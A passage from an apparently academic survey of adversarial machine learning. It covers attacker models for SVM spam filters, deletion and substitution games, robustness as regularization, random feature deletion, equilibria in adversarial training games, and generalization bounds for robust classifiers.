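In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) developed two versions of an SVM for an attacker who adds a displacement δᵢ to each spam message and leaves legitimate mail alone. The displacement can be positive or negative and can change any number of features. In a later survey, *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi explain that this model includes the costs of an attack only as limits on what the attacker can do. Within those limits, the game is zero-sum.

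The free-range attacker needs to know only the usual range of each feature, for instance from its 1st to its 99th percentile. He can move every feature up to a fraction C_f of the way towards either end:

C_f(xⱼᵐⁱⁿ − xᵢⱼ) ≤ δᵢⱼ ≤ C_f(xⱼᵐᵃˣ − xᵢⱼ).

Rescaling includes insertion, since the count of an absent word can rise from zero to C_f times its usual maximum. The attacker does best by lowering features with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Every spam message therefore moves towards the same point e, the corner of the permitted range with the lowest score, and its score becomes (1 − C_f)(w·x) + C_f(w·e).

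When C_f is 1, all the spam ends up at e. No legitimate message within the range can score lower than that, so the learner can't separate the classes. The problem starts well before C_f reaches 1. On artificial data with two well-separated classes, Zhou and colleagues found that training with C_f = 0.9 gave 50% accuracy even without an attack, while an ordinary SVM made no errors.

Their restrained attacker is more cautious because large changes can make an attack less profitable. A thief with a stolen credit card, for example, can imitate the owner's purchases by spending less, but he then also steals less. This attacker picks a legitimate target t, such as the average legitimate message, and moves each feature towards it by at most the fraction

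C_ξ(1 − C_δ|tⱼ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |tⱼ|)).

The parameters C_ξ and C_δ lie between 0 and 1. A larger C_ξ permits stronger attacks, while a larger C_δ restricts them. If both are 1 and a word occurs four times in the spam message and twice in the target, the attacker can move its count two thirds of the way to the target's, from 4 to about 2.67.

For a word absent from the spam message, xⱼ is 0 and the ratio of the absolute values is 1, so the fraction becomes C_ξ(1 − C_δ). If C_δ is 1, the fraction is 0 and the attacker can't insert the word, so the restrained model has the same gap as FSCALE. Zhou and colleagues recommend fixing one of the parameters at 1 and adjusting the other, but don't mention that this choice determines whether the model includes insertion.

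### Tests on email and web pages

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on SpamBase and on a collection of 350,000 web pages, described by the frequencies of 254 single-byte "words". They trained on about 230 emails or 3,500 pages. To simulate an attack, they moved each spam example in the test set a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table shows accuracy for values of C_f, C_δ and C_ξ at the edge of the ranges they recommend.

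| Data and classifier | No attack | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: SVM | 88.4% | 81.2% | 76.1% | 68.6% |
| Email: free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 88.0% | 86.4% | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| Email: restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Web pages: SVM | 87.1% | 76.9% | 65.9% | 51.2% |
| Web pages: free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| Web pages: restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

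(The SVM figures are from the runs with the restrained model. In the free-range runs they differed by up to about two points.)

On email, either version loses at most about one point of accuracy without an attack and gains much more under attack. On the web pages, the free-range version loses about 11 points without an attack. Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained version loses nothing there without an attack, but in their results this holds only for low values of C_ξ. At C_ξ = 0.9, its accuracy is 82.2%, almost 5 points below the SVM's.

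The email results are more relevant to insertion. With C_δ = 0.5 and C_ξ = 1, the count of an absent word could rise halfway to its average in legitimate mail. In the restrained runs on web pages, C_δ was 1, so during training the attacker couldn't add a byte that a page lacked.

The simulated attack moves spam towards legitimate examples without using the classifier's weights. Zhou and colleagues chose an attack that differs from both of their models so that the test wouldn't favour their method. This makes the gains more convincing evidence of robustness to unanticipated attacks. But a spammer who adds the words with the most negative weights could do more damage, and Zhou and colleagues did not test against one. They also didn't compare their method with FDROP or FSCALE, so their results don't show how much a filter gains from training against added words instead of deleted or rescaled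 ones.

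## What the trained classifier becomes insensitive to

In all of these games, the designer fixes the permitted changes before training, although Teo and colleagues chose limits such as K, l and u using tuning data. Training then optimizes the weights to keep the margin large under those changes.

### Keeping the margin and keeping the score

The worst-case loss is zero if every permitted version of the input has a margin of at least 1, however much the score varies among them. This condition is weaker than exact invariance, which requires the score to stay the same. In the earlier example with four equal features, FDROP gave each a weight of 1/3. Deleting any one of them lowers the margin from 4/3 to 1, so the loss is still zero. A linear classifier that is exactly invariant to the deletion of any feature would need a weight of zero on all of them, and would therefore ignore its input.

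Exact invariance to small changes also implies invariance to the larger changes they add up to. If a digit classifier's score never changes when an image is rotated by 10 degrees, it doesn't change after 18 such rotations either, so a 6 scores the same as a 9. Two single-letter edits turn "Viagra" into "diagram", and enough of them can turn any text into any other. A filter exactly invariant to single-letter edits would therefore give every text the same score. The worst-case loss avoids this because it covers only the permitted versions of each training example. A classifier can keep its margin on every 6 in the training set rotated by up to 10 degrees and still change its answer somewhere between 10 and 180 degrees.

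Where the changes can't add up to a different label, exact invariance is the better choice. A filter that converts all text to lower case before counting words has nothing to fear from changes in capitalization. (Monotone models, which a later section covers, achieve a one-sided version of this for added features.)

A classifier can also have either property without the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier that multiplies the input by a matrix. The matrix's largest singular value is the most it can magnify a change in the input, its null space contains the changes that have no effect, and neither determines the other. The invented spam filter from the earlier sections, with weights of 1.5 for "pills", 0.5 for "free", −1 for "meeting" and −2 for "thesis", is very sensitive to an added "thesis".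 But adding "free" twice and "meeting" once leaves its score unchanged, even though nobody designed it to ignore that edit.

### The penalty that each attack adds

For a linear classifier, we can write a formula for how much the attacker's best reply lowers the margin, and this amount acts as a penalty on the weights. The table gives this penalty for four attacks on the same filter. The last three columns show how much the margin falls for two spam messages and one legitimate message, in that order.

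| Permitted attack on one message | Fall in the margin | "pills" twice, "free" once | "free" three times | "meeting" twice, "thesis" once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | Largest contribution | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Change every count by up to 0.1 | 0.1 × sum of the absolute weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move the vector of counts a distance of 0.1 | 0.1 × ‖w‖ | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Change the counts by 0.1 in total | 0.1 × largest absolute weight | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

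The last three attacks add an ordinary norm of the weights, which is the same for every message. (A cap on the largest weight is the right defence against the attack in the last row.) Deletion of K features adds the sum of the K largest contributions, which depends on the message. Under deletion, a large weight on a rare word adds nothing for messages that lack the word, whereas a norm penalty is the same however often the word occurs in the training data.

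FDROP's filter becomes insensitive to the loss of words that supported the correct label in its training messages. The deletion penalty alone does little to limit the weight of a word that rarely occurred in those messages, so FDROP still needs the usual penalty on squared weights.

All four penalties are inside the hinge loss. The legitimate message in the table has a margin of 4, which the worst deletion reduces to 2, so it adds nothing to the loss. An ordinary regularizer is outside the hinge loss and adds to the objective even when every example has a large margin. A per-example attack is therefore not quite equivalent to regularization, even when its penalty is a norm.

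### When robustness equals regularization

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found an attacker for whom the two are the same. He has a single budget c for the whole training set. He may move each example xᵢ by any displacement δᵢ, as long as the lengths of all the displacements add up to at most c. For every choice of weights w and constant b, the largest total loss he can cause is

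max Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b)) = c‖w‖ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The right-hand side is the objective of a support vector machine (SVM) with a penalty on the length of the weight vector. The usual SVM squares that length, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions have the same solutions once the constants are adjusted. Training an ordinary SVM is therefore equivalent to solving a zero-sum game, although the SVM's designers never mentioned an opponent.

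The proof compares using the attacker's whole budget, c, on one example with spreading it over several. Suppose the weight vector has length 2, c is 1, and the classifier gets some example wrong with a margin of −0.5. If the attacker uses the whole budget on that example, its margin falls by 2, to −2.5, and its loss rises from 1.5 to 3.5, an increase of exactly c‖w‖. Spreading the budget can't raise the total loss by more, because a displacement of length a raises the loss of an example by at most a‖w‖, and the lengths add up to at most c.

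The theorem has three conditions:

- No linear classifier gets every training example right. This guarantees that the attacker always finds a misclassified example, whatever the weights.
- The set of possible disturbances is bounded and symmetric, so that any disturbance can do as much harm in one direction as in the other.
- All the examples share one budget.

If the first condition fails, the penalty may overstate the damage. Suppose the weights and budget are the same, but every example has a margin of at least 2. The attacker can lower a margin of 2 to 0, which causes a loss of 1, while the penalty is 2. If every example is more than a distance c from the boundary, multiplying all the weights by a large enough number brings the worst-case loss to zero, and nothing in the robust problem then keeps the weights small.

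This condition probably fails in much of the data on which the deletion games were tested. The competition mail had 4,000 training messages and 206,908 words, and with so many more words than messages, a linear classifier can almost always fit every label. It can probably also do so for 100 images of digits with 784 pixels each. For such data, the regularized objective is only an upper bound on the loss the attacker can cause.

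Deletion also violates the other two conditions. It can only move a word count towards zero, and which moves are possible depends on the message. FDROP's attacker also has a separate budget for every message. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative, because a budget of c for each of n examples allows a total disturbance of nc and can produce a penalty n times as large. The objection is fair if the disturbance is noise, which is unlikely to hit every example in the worst direction at once. It is weaker for spam, because a spammer can alter every message he sends, and a model in which he uses his whole budget on one message doesn't describe him well.

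The theorem does explain why an ordinary SVM has some robustness without being trained for it. The SVM's penalty on squared weights protects against small displacements that are equally likely to point in any direction. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to data that can't be negative. It removes the regularizer from an SVM, trains against uncertainty in the inputs instead, and compares the two classifiers on chemical measurements of wine.

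With a kernel, the implied attacker moves examples in the space that the kernel defines. The separability condition matters even more here because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a Gaussian kernel always makes the training examples separable, which again leaves only an upper bound. They also show that, for a continuous kernel on a bounded set of inputs, small changes to an input cause only small movements in the kernel's space, so robustness there implies robustness to edits of the inputs themselves.

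The reverse doesn't hold. An appendix to the paper claimed that, for kernels based on distance, disturbances to the input match disturbances in the kernel's space exactly. *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi, 2013) gives a counterexample. A Gaussian kernel maps every input to a vector of length 1. If w is the vector of some input x, the inner product of w with the vector of x is 1, and no edit to x can raise it. An attacker who moves freely in the kernel's space can raise it by reaching vectors that correspond to no input. The comment adds that none of the paper's main results depended on the claim.

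### Random deletion

Random deletion also penalizes the weights, and comparing its penalty with FDROP's shows how the two methods differ. *Learning with Marginalized Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2013) applies the averaging described earlier to several losses and kinds of noise. The result is simplest for the squared loss (1 − y(w·x))². If the noise leaves the average input unchanged, the average loss is the original loss plus the variance of the score w·x. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² on every feature, this variance is σ²‖w‖², the ordinary penalty on squared weights.

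Now let each feature disappear with probability q, and multiply the surviving ones by 1/(1 − q) so that the average input stays the same. The extra term becomes

q/(1 − q) × Σⱼ cⱼ²,

where cⱼ is again the contribution of feature j to the margin. Random deletion thus penalizes the squares of all the contributions, including the negative ones, while worst-case deletion penalizes only the K largest.

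Both penalties favour spreading the weight, but they can rank two filters differently. Suppose one filter has contributions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on some message, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so both have a margin of 1. At q = 0.5 the random penalty is 0.5 for the first filter and 0.44 for the second, so it favours the second. But the worst single deletion leaves the first filter with a margin of 0.5 and the second with 0.4, so FDROP with K = 1 favours the first.

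A classifier can also be trained with Poisson noise, which replaces each word count with a random number whose average is that count and has no parameter to tune. Like deletion and rescaling, it leaves a count of zero at zero, so it doesn't prepare a filter for inserted words either.

When half of the pixels were missing from the MNIST test images, training with random deletion reportedly improved on training without it by 40% for the squared loss, 47% for the exponential loss and 60% for the logistic loss. In the same experiments, described earlier, FDROP improved only modestly on the hinge loss.

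Perhaps more surprisingly, training with random deletion also reduced errors on intact data. On Amazon product reviews, the number of errors fell by up to 22%, and the best values of q were about 0.8 to 0.9. In the longer version of the paper, van der Maaten and colleagues report that errors rose steeply above 0.9. They suggest that heavy deletion keeps the classifier from relying on irrelevant words, since few of the words in a review express an opinion. On DNA sequences, where the task was to find the boundaries between coding and non-coding regions, the best values were only 0.15 to 0.4, and the number of errors fell by about 15%.

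Worst-case training could not work with close to 80% of the words deleted, because an attacker who chooses which words to delete would remove every one that supports the right label. Random deletion at that rate still leaves a sample of the review's opinions. A random deletion rate and a worst-case budget K are therefore not comparable, even when they remove the same number of features.

In many of these experiments, the best setting for the ordinary penalty on squared weights was zero once training included random deletion, because the deletion already regularized the classifier. Neural networks use the same technique, called dropout, on their internal units as well as their inputs. Because these networks are not linear, the average over deletions generally has no simple formula, so training draws new random deletions instead.

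### When the label changes too

This training assumes that the permitted changes don't alter the true label, which may not hold even in the deletion game. In Globerson and Roweis's digit experiment, the attacker removed the strokes that distinguish a 5 from a 3. If a person would also read the altered 5 as a 3, the label is wrong, and training teaches the classifier to repeat the mistake.

Short emails raise the same problem. With K = 14, the value chosen for the competition mail, the attacker can delete every word of a message that has 14 or fewer different words, leaving an empty message that is neither spam nor legitimate. If the filter has no constant that the attacker can't change, such a message has a loss of at least 1 whatever the weights are. A limit that grows with the length of the message would avoid this but would add another parameter.

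Tuning K on validation data helps somewhat, because if the allowed changes make too many of the original labels wrong, the training examples contradict each other and accuracy falls. But the usual robustness tests can't detect the problem. They give each altered input the label of the original, so a classifier that still outputs "5" for a shape everyone reads as a 3 counts as robust.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this insensitivity into an attack. It makes a small change that alters the meaning of the input but not the prediction, the reverse of the usual attack. They used it against some of the best adversarially trained image classifiers of the time, and against classifiers with certificates, which are proofs that no change within a given limit alters the prediction. The certificates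 were valid, but human labellers assigned some of the altered images to a different class, so the unchanged predictions for those images were now wrong.

They also found that defences against the familiar attack made classifiers worse at handling the new one. The 2019 paper on excessive invariance had already warned that robustness to only one of the two would not be enough. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to the datasets, which contain overly robust features that predict the label. Suppose, for example, that every spam message in the training data ends with the same long advertising footer. A filter that relies only on the footer still catches spam after any 14 deletions and makes no mistakes on similar test mail. But it also blocks a customer's complaint that quotes the footer and nothing else from the advertisement.

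Each transformation added to the set protects the classifier against some edits but may also force it to ignore a difference that matters, so a larger set is not automatically safer. Letting the set vary between examples helps if someone knows at what point a transformation changes the label. This is easy to check by eye for rotated digits but much harder for a bag of words, because the meaning of a message can depend on a single word.

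### Replacing a word with an equivalent one

Some edits preserve the label better than deletion does. A spammer who writes "tablets" instead of "pills" still has a readable offer, and as Li and Vorobeychik argued, counting this as one removal and one insertion exaggerates his effort. The same tools can describe the substitution directly. Suppose the designer groups words that mean the same, and the attacker may replace any word in a spam message with another from its group. He will choose the one with the lowest weight, so the margin falls by

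Σⱼ xⱼ(wⱼ − the lowest weight in the group of word j).

This penalty is convex in the weights, so training against substitution is no harder in principle than training against deletion. It penalizes differences between weights within a group, rather than large contributions as the deletion penalty does. Suppose "pills" has a weight of 1.5, "tablets" 0.3 and "free" 0.5, and a message contains "pills" twice and "free" once. Its margin is 3.5, and replacing both copies of "pills" with "tablets" lowers it to 1.1. If "pills" and "tablets" both had a weight of 0.9, the substitution would leave the margin at 2.3.

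Equal weights within each group make the filter exactly invariant to these substitutions. The designer can get the same result without the game by counting all the words in a group as one feature, which seems preferable when the groups are certain. The game is useful when the words are only roughly equivalent, because the learner can then keep two weights different if the difference is worth the penalty.

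Feature selection can make a spam filter easier to evade. If "pills" and "tablets" usually occur in the same messages, a method that keeps only the most informative words may drop "tablets". Replacing "pills" with "tablets" then has the same effect as deleting "pills". New misspellings work the same way. FDROP therefore covers up to K substitutions by words the filter doesn't count, but it is too pessimistic about synonyms that the filter still counts as evidence of spam.

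### Estimating the changes from data

The designer could choose the wrong transformations, and tuning K may not reveal the mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest using data instead, by splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction of the differences would indicate which norm to use, and their total size would indicate the budget c. They similarly interpret the common practice of rescaling all features to the same variance as assuming that features which vary more are also disturbed more.

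If the learner knows how likely different amounts of disturbance are, it can use the theorem to set the penalty. To minimize the expected worst-case loss, c should be the average total disturbance, which is 4 if the total is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The learner can instead choose c so that the total disturbance has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The regularized objective is then an upper bound on the loss on the disturbed data with a probability of at least 95%.

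Random deletion is more direct because each feature has its own deletion probability. For example, van der Maaten and colleagues describe a search engine that skips a feature when computing it takes too long. The engine's owner can measure how often this happens and train with that rate. Known failure rates of sensors can be used in the same way. Van der Maaten and colleagues also propose fitting the probabilities to the difference between the training data and the data the classifier will be used on, but leave this for later work.

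These estimates suit changes that happen regardless of the classifier, such as sensor failures. A spammer's edits depend on the filter, so the rate at which "pills" disappeared from last year's spam may poorly predict how often it will disappear once the filter relies on the word. The designer could still use measured changes to help set a minimum for the transformation set, then add edits that the spammer could easily make but has had no reason to make so far.

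## Equilibrium and generalization guarantees

In the games so far, the learner fixes the weights and the attacker then chooses his edits knowing them. A real spammer may know less about the filter, which could weaken him unless the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. If it has one, the attacker can do as much damage by committing first as by moving second. The learner also needs to know whether a filter that withstands the attacker on the training messages will withstand him on new ones, and answering that requires separate assumptions.

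### What the attacker gains by seeing the filter

In the FDROP example with a single message, four features equal to 1, K = 1 and C = 1, a learner that moves first gives each feature a weight of 1/3, and the objective is 0.222 whichever feature the attacker deletes. If the attacker moves first and deletes, say, the first feature, the learner gives each of the other three a weight of 1/3, and the objective is 0.167. The attacker therefore gains 0.056 by moving second, and the game has no equilibrium in which the attacker always deletes the same feature.

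Minimax theorems rule out such a gap when the payoff is convex in the minimizing player's choice and concave in the maximizing player's choice. FDROP's payoff is convex in the weights, but it is also convex in the deletions because the hinge loss is a convex function of the margin. These theorems therefore don't apply directly.

A theorem by Fan guarantees an equilibrium if the attacker may use a mixed strategy, which means choosing a probability for each possible set of deletions. His expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from these sets, weighted by their probabilities. It is therefore linear in the probabilities, and so concave, as the theorem requires. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses the same theorem for attackers who move each input a limited distance.

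The learner doesn't need to mix, because it can replace a random choice among several weight vectors with their average. The hinge loss is convex in the weights, so the average vector's loss on any edited message is at most the average of the separate losses, and the penalty on squared weights doesn't rise either. In the example, the attacker deletes each feature with probability 1/4. The learner's best reply is again a weight of 1/3 on every feature, which gives an objective of 0.222, so the order of moves no longer matters.

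In general, the missing shares qᵢⱼ in FDROP's dual, which the chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues derives, give the attacker a best mixed strategy. He always deletes K whole features but chooses them at random, so that feature j disappears from example i with probability qᵢⱼ. A short argument shows that no mixed strategy is better for him:

1. If the shares are fixed, what remains of FDROP's dual is the dual of an ordinary SVM trained on the partly deleted messages. A learner who knows the shares therefore can't bring the objective on those messages below FDROP's optimum.
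2. The partly deleted message is the average of the attacker's random versions. By convexity, the expected loss over these versions is at least the loss on their average.
3. The learner therefore can't get below FDROP's optimum against the random deletions either, and FDROP's weights limit the attacker to exactly that value.

A spammer who knows the training data and the method can therefore compute the shares without seeing the weights, and do as much damage on average as one who has seen them. This makes FDROP's assumption that the attacker sees the weights less pessimistic than it looks. Its assumptions that he knows the data and wants to maximize the loss on every message, including legitimate mail, are more pessimistic.

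The argument also requires the payoffs to sum to zero. If the spammer's payoff includes a penalty for editing, or if he has a goal other than increasing the learner's loss, committing first can help or hurt a player, as the next section explains.

### Filters drawn at random

The learner uses the hinge loss because it is convenient, but the goal is to make few mistakes. The 0–1 loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction. It isn't convex, so the average of two filters can do worse than a random choice between them.

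Suppose legitimate messages contain either both of the words "pills" and "tablets" or neither, while a spammer needs only one of them and can choose which. A linear filter blocks messages with positive scores. One filter has a weight of 1 for "pills" and −1 for "tablets", and a second has the signs reversed. Both give legitimate messages a score of zero and let them through, and each blocks one version of the spam. No linear filter can let all the legitimate mail through and block both versions, because the two spam scores have the same sum as the two legitimate scores, even if the filter has a constant term, so they can't both be positive. A spammer who knows such a filter can therefore always get through. If the learner picks one of the two filters at random for each message, it blocks half of the spam whichever word the spammer uses. Averaging the two filters instead gives weights of zero,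 which block nothing.

Meunier and colleagues prove that when the learner and the attacker both randomize, the lowest risk the learner can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by committing first. Their theorem needs a bounded loss and a continuity condition, which the 0–1 loss meets for linear classifiers and for most neural networks. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The learner may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimal risk, although an exact equilibrium exists if it chooses from a finite list of classifiers.

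Randomizing makes up for a set of classifiers that is too small. In the example with "pills" and "tablets", a filter with an extra feature for messages that contain both words could block both versions of the spam without randomizing. A larger set would also do better than randomizing in the example from Meunier and colleagues. They place one class at 0 on a line and the other at −1 and 1, and let the attacker move each point by up to 1. Each of their two classifiers is then always wrong, and a random choice between them is wrong three quarters of the time. A rule that always predicts the class at 0 is wrong only half of the time, so the random choice is optimal only for a learner restricted to those two classifiers.

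Meunier and colleagues also point out that the result for convex losses is limited, because earlier work has shown that no convex loss is a faithful substitute for the 0–1 loss when an attacker can change the inputs. FDROP's weights are optimal for the hinge loss, but another filter might make fewer mistakes under attack.

Randomization takes a lot of computation in practice. An attacker can find the worst deletions against one linear filter by sorting, but finding the worst edit against a mixture of classifiers is usually NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) adds that the general algorithms for finding mixed equilibria in continuous games are impractical or infeasible here, and that some require a player whose moves have no limits.

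Mixtures of networks have brought only small gains so far. Meunier and colleagues trained them against small changes to every pixel on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Under attack, the mixtures were a little over 1% more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took twelve times as long. They ran each setting only twice, kept the better run, and considered it hard to draw precise conclusions.

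A random filter is also weak against repeated attempts. If it blocks half of them, a sender who needs to deliver only one message, as with malware, has a better than 99.9% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

### Why taking turns may not reach the equilibrium

Adversarial training, the usual way to make neural networks robust, alternates between finding the changes to the training examples that most harm the current model and updating the model on the changed examples. The attacker and the classifier each respond to the other's last move, and this can continue forever without reaching an equilibrium, even when one exists.

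FDROP's four-feature message shows that a learner who trains only on the latest attack can fail to reach the equilibrium. The attacker deletes the first feature, and the learner responds with weights of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The attacker then deletes the second feature. If the learner trains only on the message with that deletion, its weights become 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 1/3. The zero weight keeps moving from one feature to another, and the worst-case objective is 0.5 after every round, compared with 0.222 at the equilibrium. The bundle method starts with the same deletion but reaches the equilibrium in four rounds because it keeps information from earlier deletions.

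Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove a similar result for an attacker who can raise or lower every feature by up to ε. The learner trains a linear SVM. Given the label y, the features are independent and feature j has mean yμⱼ. They call feature j non-robust if |μⱼ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its mean.

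Suppose μⱼ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. If the feature has a positive weight, the attacker lowers its average in spam from 0.01 to −0.01. A learner that trains on these messages gives the feature a negative weight, treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker now does best by raising the average to 0.03, and the learner makes the weight positive again. If there are many such features and the penalty on squared weights is strong enough, the weights never converge.

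This game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its average, here 0.01 instead of the full 0.02. The feature then averages zero in both classes, so the learner gives it zero weight, and no other change would help the attacker. Every equilibrium leads to the same classifier. The partial shift has the same effect as the fractional deletions in FDROP, since it weakens a feature just enough that the learner gains nothing by giving it either a positive or a negative weight.

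*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) seems to contradict this. It proves that the game between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker has no equilibrium, and that some randomized classifier beats any deterministic one. But Balcan and colleagues explain that the attacker in the 2020 paper leaves an input alone when changing it wouldn't alter the prediction, whereas their attacker changes it anyway. Whether an equilibrium exists can thus depend on how the attacker treats such inputs, even though this doesn't affect the number of mistakes.

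To fix this, Balcan and colleagues put the formula for the attacker's best reply into the loss and minimize the result directly, as FDROP and FSCALE do. They prove that the solution ignores every non-robust feature. They then compared direct minimization with alternating training on artificial data with one robust feature, which agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features with the values of μⱼ and ε given above. The classifier from alternating training was right on every unaltered test example, but the attacker could make it wrong on all of them. The classifier from direct minimization was right 70% of the time with or without an attack.

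On images of the digits 0 and 1, with pixel changes of up to a quarter of the full range, direct minimization reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, while alternating training reached about 20%. The difference depended on how many gradient steps the learner took in each round. With one step, the two methods did about equally well. With two steps, the accuracy of alternating training under attack fell by 10%, and with three it fell by almost 20%. This is expected, because a single step on freshly attacked examples is also a subgradient step on the worst-case loss, and the learner starts to fit old edits only when it keeps training on them.

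The theorem assumes that each player finds a perfect reply every time, but practical adversarial training usually finds new edits before each step, so the theorem exaggerates the problems of practical training. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) criticizes the existing equilibrium theory for covering only toy models and players who don't change over time. However, it describes a similar mechanism in neural networks. Their accuracy under attack on new data can fall late in training, which the paper attributes to non-robust features that the network has memorized.

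### From training messages to new ones

The average worst-case loss is an upper bound on the share of training messages that the attacker can get misclassified. Extending the guarantee to new messages requires a proof that the filter has not merely fitted its training set. Dekel and Shamir give such proofs for both of their methods and note that Globerson and Roweis did not discuss the question. In both proofs, they define risk as the probability that some permitted deletion makes the classifier wrong on a new message.

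The bound for the linear program assumes that no feature exceeds 1 in absolute value and that the classifier has no constant b. As before, B is the cap on the weights, vⱼ the value of feature j, V(J) the total value of the surviving features and P the least that this total can be. Choose a number κ, and let L be the share of training examples on which some permitted deletion leaves a margin below κV(J)/P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the risk is at most

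L + √(2Lβ/(n − 1)) + 2β/(n − 1), where β = ln(n/δ) + Σⱼ ln max(1, 4PB/(κvⱼ)).

The proof uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which gives a weaker guarantee the more precisely the learner had to choose the classifier. If every surviving feature's weight changes by at most κvⱼ/(2P), the margin changes by at most half the required amount. The learner could therefore pick any point in a small box around the weights without much effect on robustness. The permitted weights also form a box, with sides of length 2B, and β grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two volumes. With unit values, B = 1, κ = 1 and P = 47, each weight may move by about 0.01 in either direction, and each feature adds ln 188, or 5.2, to β. Dekel and Shamir see this as a theoretical reason for capping the largest weight, since the cap gives the permitted weights the same shape as the box around the solution.

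The bound holds simultaneously for all classifiers within the cap, however the learner found them. It therefore covers an FDROP filter with weights below B, although FDROP training doesn't aim for these margins.

The bound for the Perceptron uses an online-to-batch argument. During training, each example is new to the classifier that meets it, so the average loss over the pass is a fair estimate of the loss on new examples. Because the loss is convex, the classifier with the averaged weights does no worse than the average of all the classifiers visited. If the absolute feature values of each example add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected worst-case loss of the final classifier exceeds that of the best classifier within the cap by at most

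(3B + V/P) √(2(d + 1 + ln(2/δ))/n),

where V is the total value of all the features. The expected loss is an upper bound on the risk.

The table applies both bounds to two problems, one roughly as large as half of SpamBase and the other roughly as large as a pair of MNIST digits. All features have a value of 1, B and κ are 1, and δ is 0.05. For the linear program, L is assumed to be zero.

| Bound | 57 features, 2,300 examples, N = 10 | 784 features, 12,000 examples, N = 84 |
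|---|---|---|
| Linear program, formula above | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| Linear program, tighter form | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Perceptron, formula above (added to the best possible loss) | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| Perceptron, before simplification (added to the best possible loss) | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The value of 1.04 guarantees nothing, since a probability is never above 1. Dekel and Shamir derive the formula from a tighter bound, which reduces to 1 − exp(−β/(n − 1)) when L is zero. For the digits, this tighter bound guarantees that the attacker can defeat the classifier on at most 41% of new images. Lowering it to 5% would require roughly 120,000 images of the two digits, and MNIST has about 14,000.

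The Perceptron's bound becomes much looser in its final step, which merges a term for the training pass with a term for chance. Adding the two terms directly, before they are merged, gives the last row. Even then, the values are added to the best possible loss, which isn't zero here. If the feature values add up to at most 1 and no weight exceeds 1, then w·x is at most 1, while an intact spam example needs a margin of 57/47, or 1.21. The constant b can make up the difference for one class only by reducing the margin for the other.

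The results for the linear program also depend heavily on the assumption that L is zero. If 5% of the spam-sized training set misses the required margin, the formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.27. Word counts above 1 would need rescaling, and smaller feature values make it harder to reach the margin without exceeding the cap.

The attacker's strength has little direct effect on the bound. In the spam-sized problem, raising N from 10 to 30 even lowers the bound from 0.27 to 0.24, because P gets smaller. A stronger attacker affects the bound indirectly, through L, because fewer training examples will keep the required margin when he can delete 30 of the 57 features.

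### Arbitrary transformation sets

Dekel and Shamir's proofs use the structure of linear classifiers and deletions. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) studies classes of finite VC dimension when the attacker can choose from an arbitrary set of versions of each input. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers without a constant term, it equals the number of features.

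Without an attacker, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. The learner picks the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training mistakes, and with enough examples that classifier's error rate on new data is close to the best in the class. Montasser and colleagues show that, with an attacker, picking the classifier that makes the fewest training mistakes under the worst permitted changes can fail. They construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1, and a transformation set, for which no learner that must choose from the class succeeds, even though the class contains a classifier that the attacker can never defeat. For any number of training examples, there is a case in which such a learner has a risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

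In their construction, the attacker can move each input within a small region around it, and the regions of different inputs don't overlap. Every classifier labels the inputs themselves correctly but mislabels other points in some of the regions. No two classifiers mislabel the same point, so the class can't label many points in every possible way, which keeps its VC dimension low. But the regions where a classifier makes errors can form any pattern, so knowing which classifiers make no errors in the training regions reveals little about their errors in other regions.

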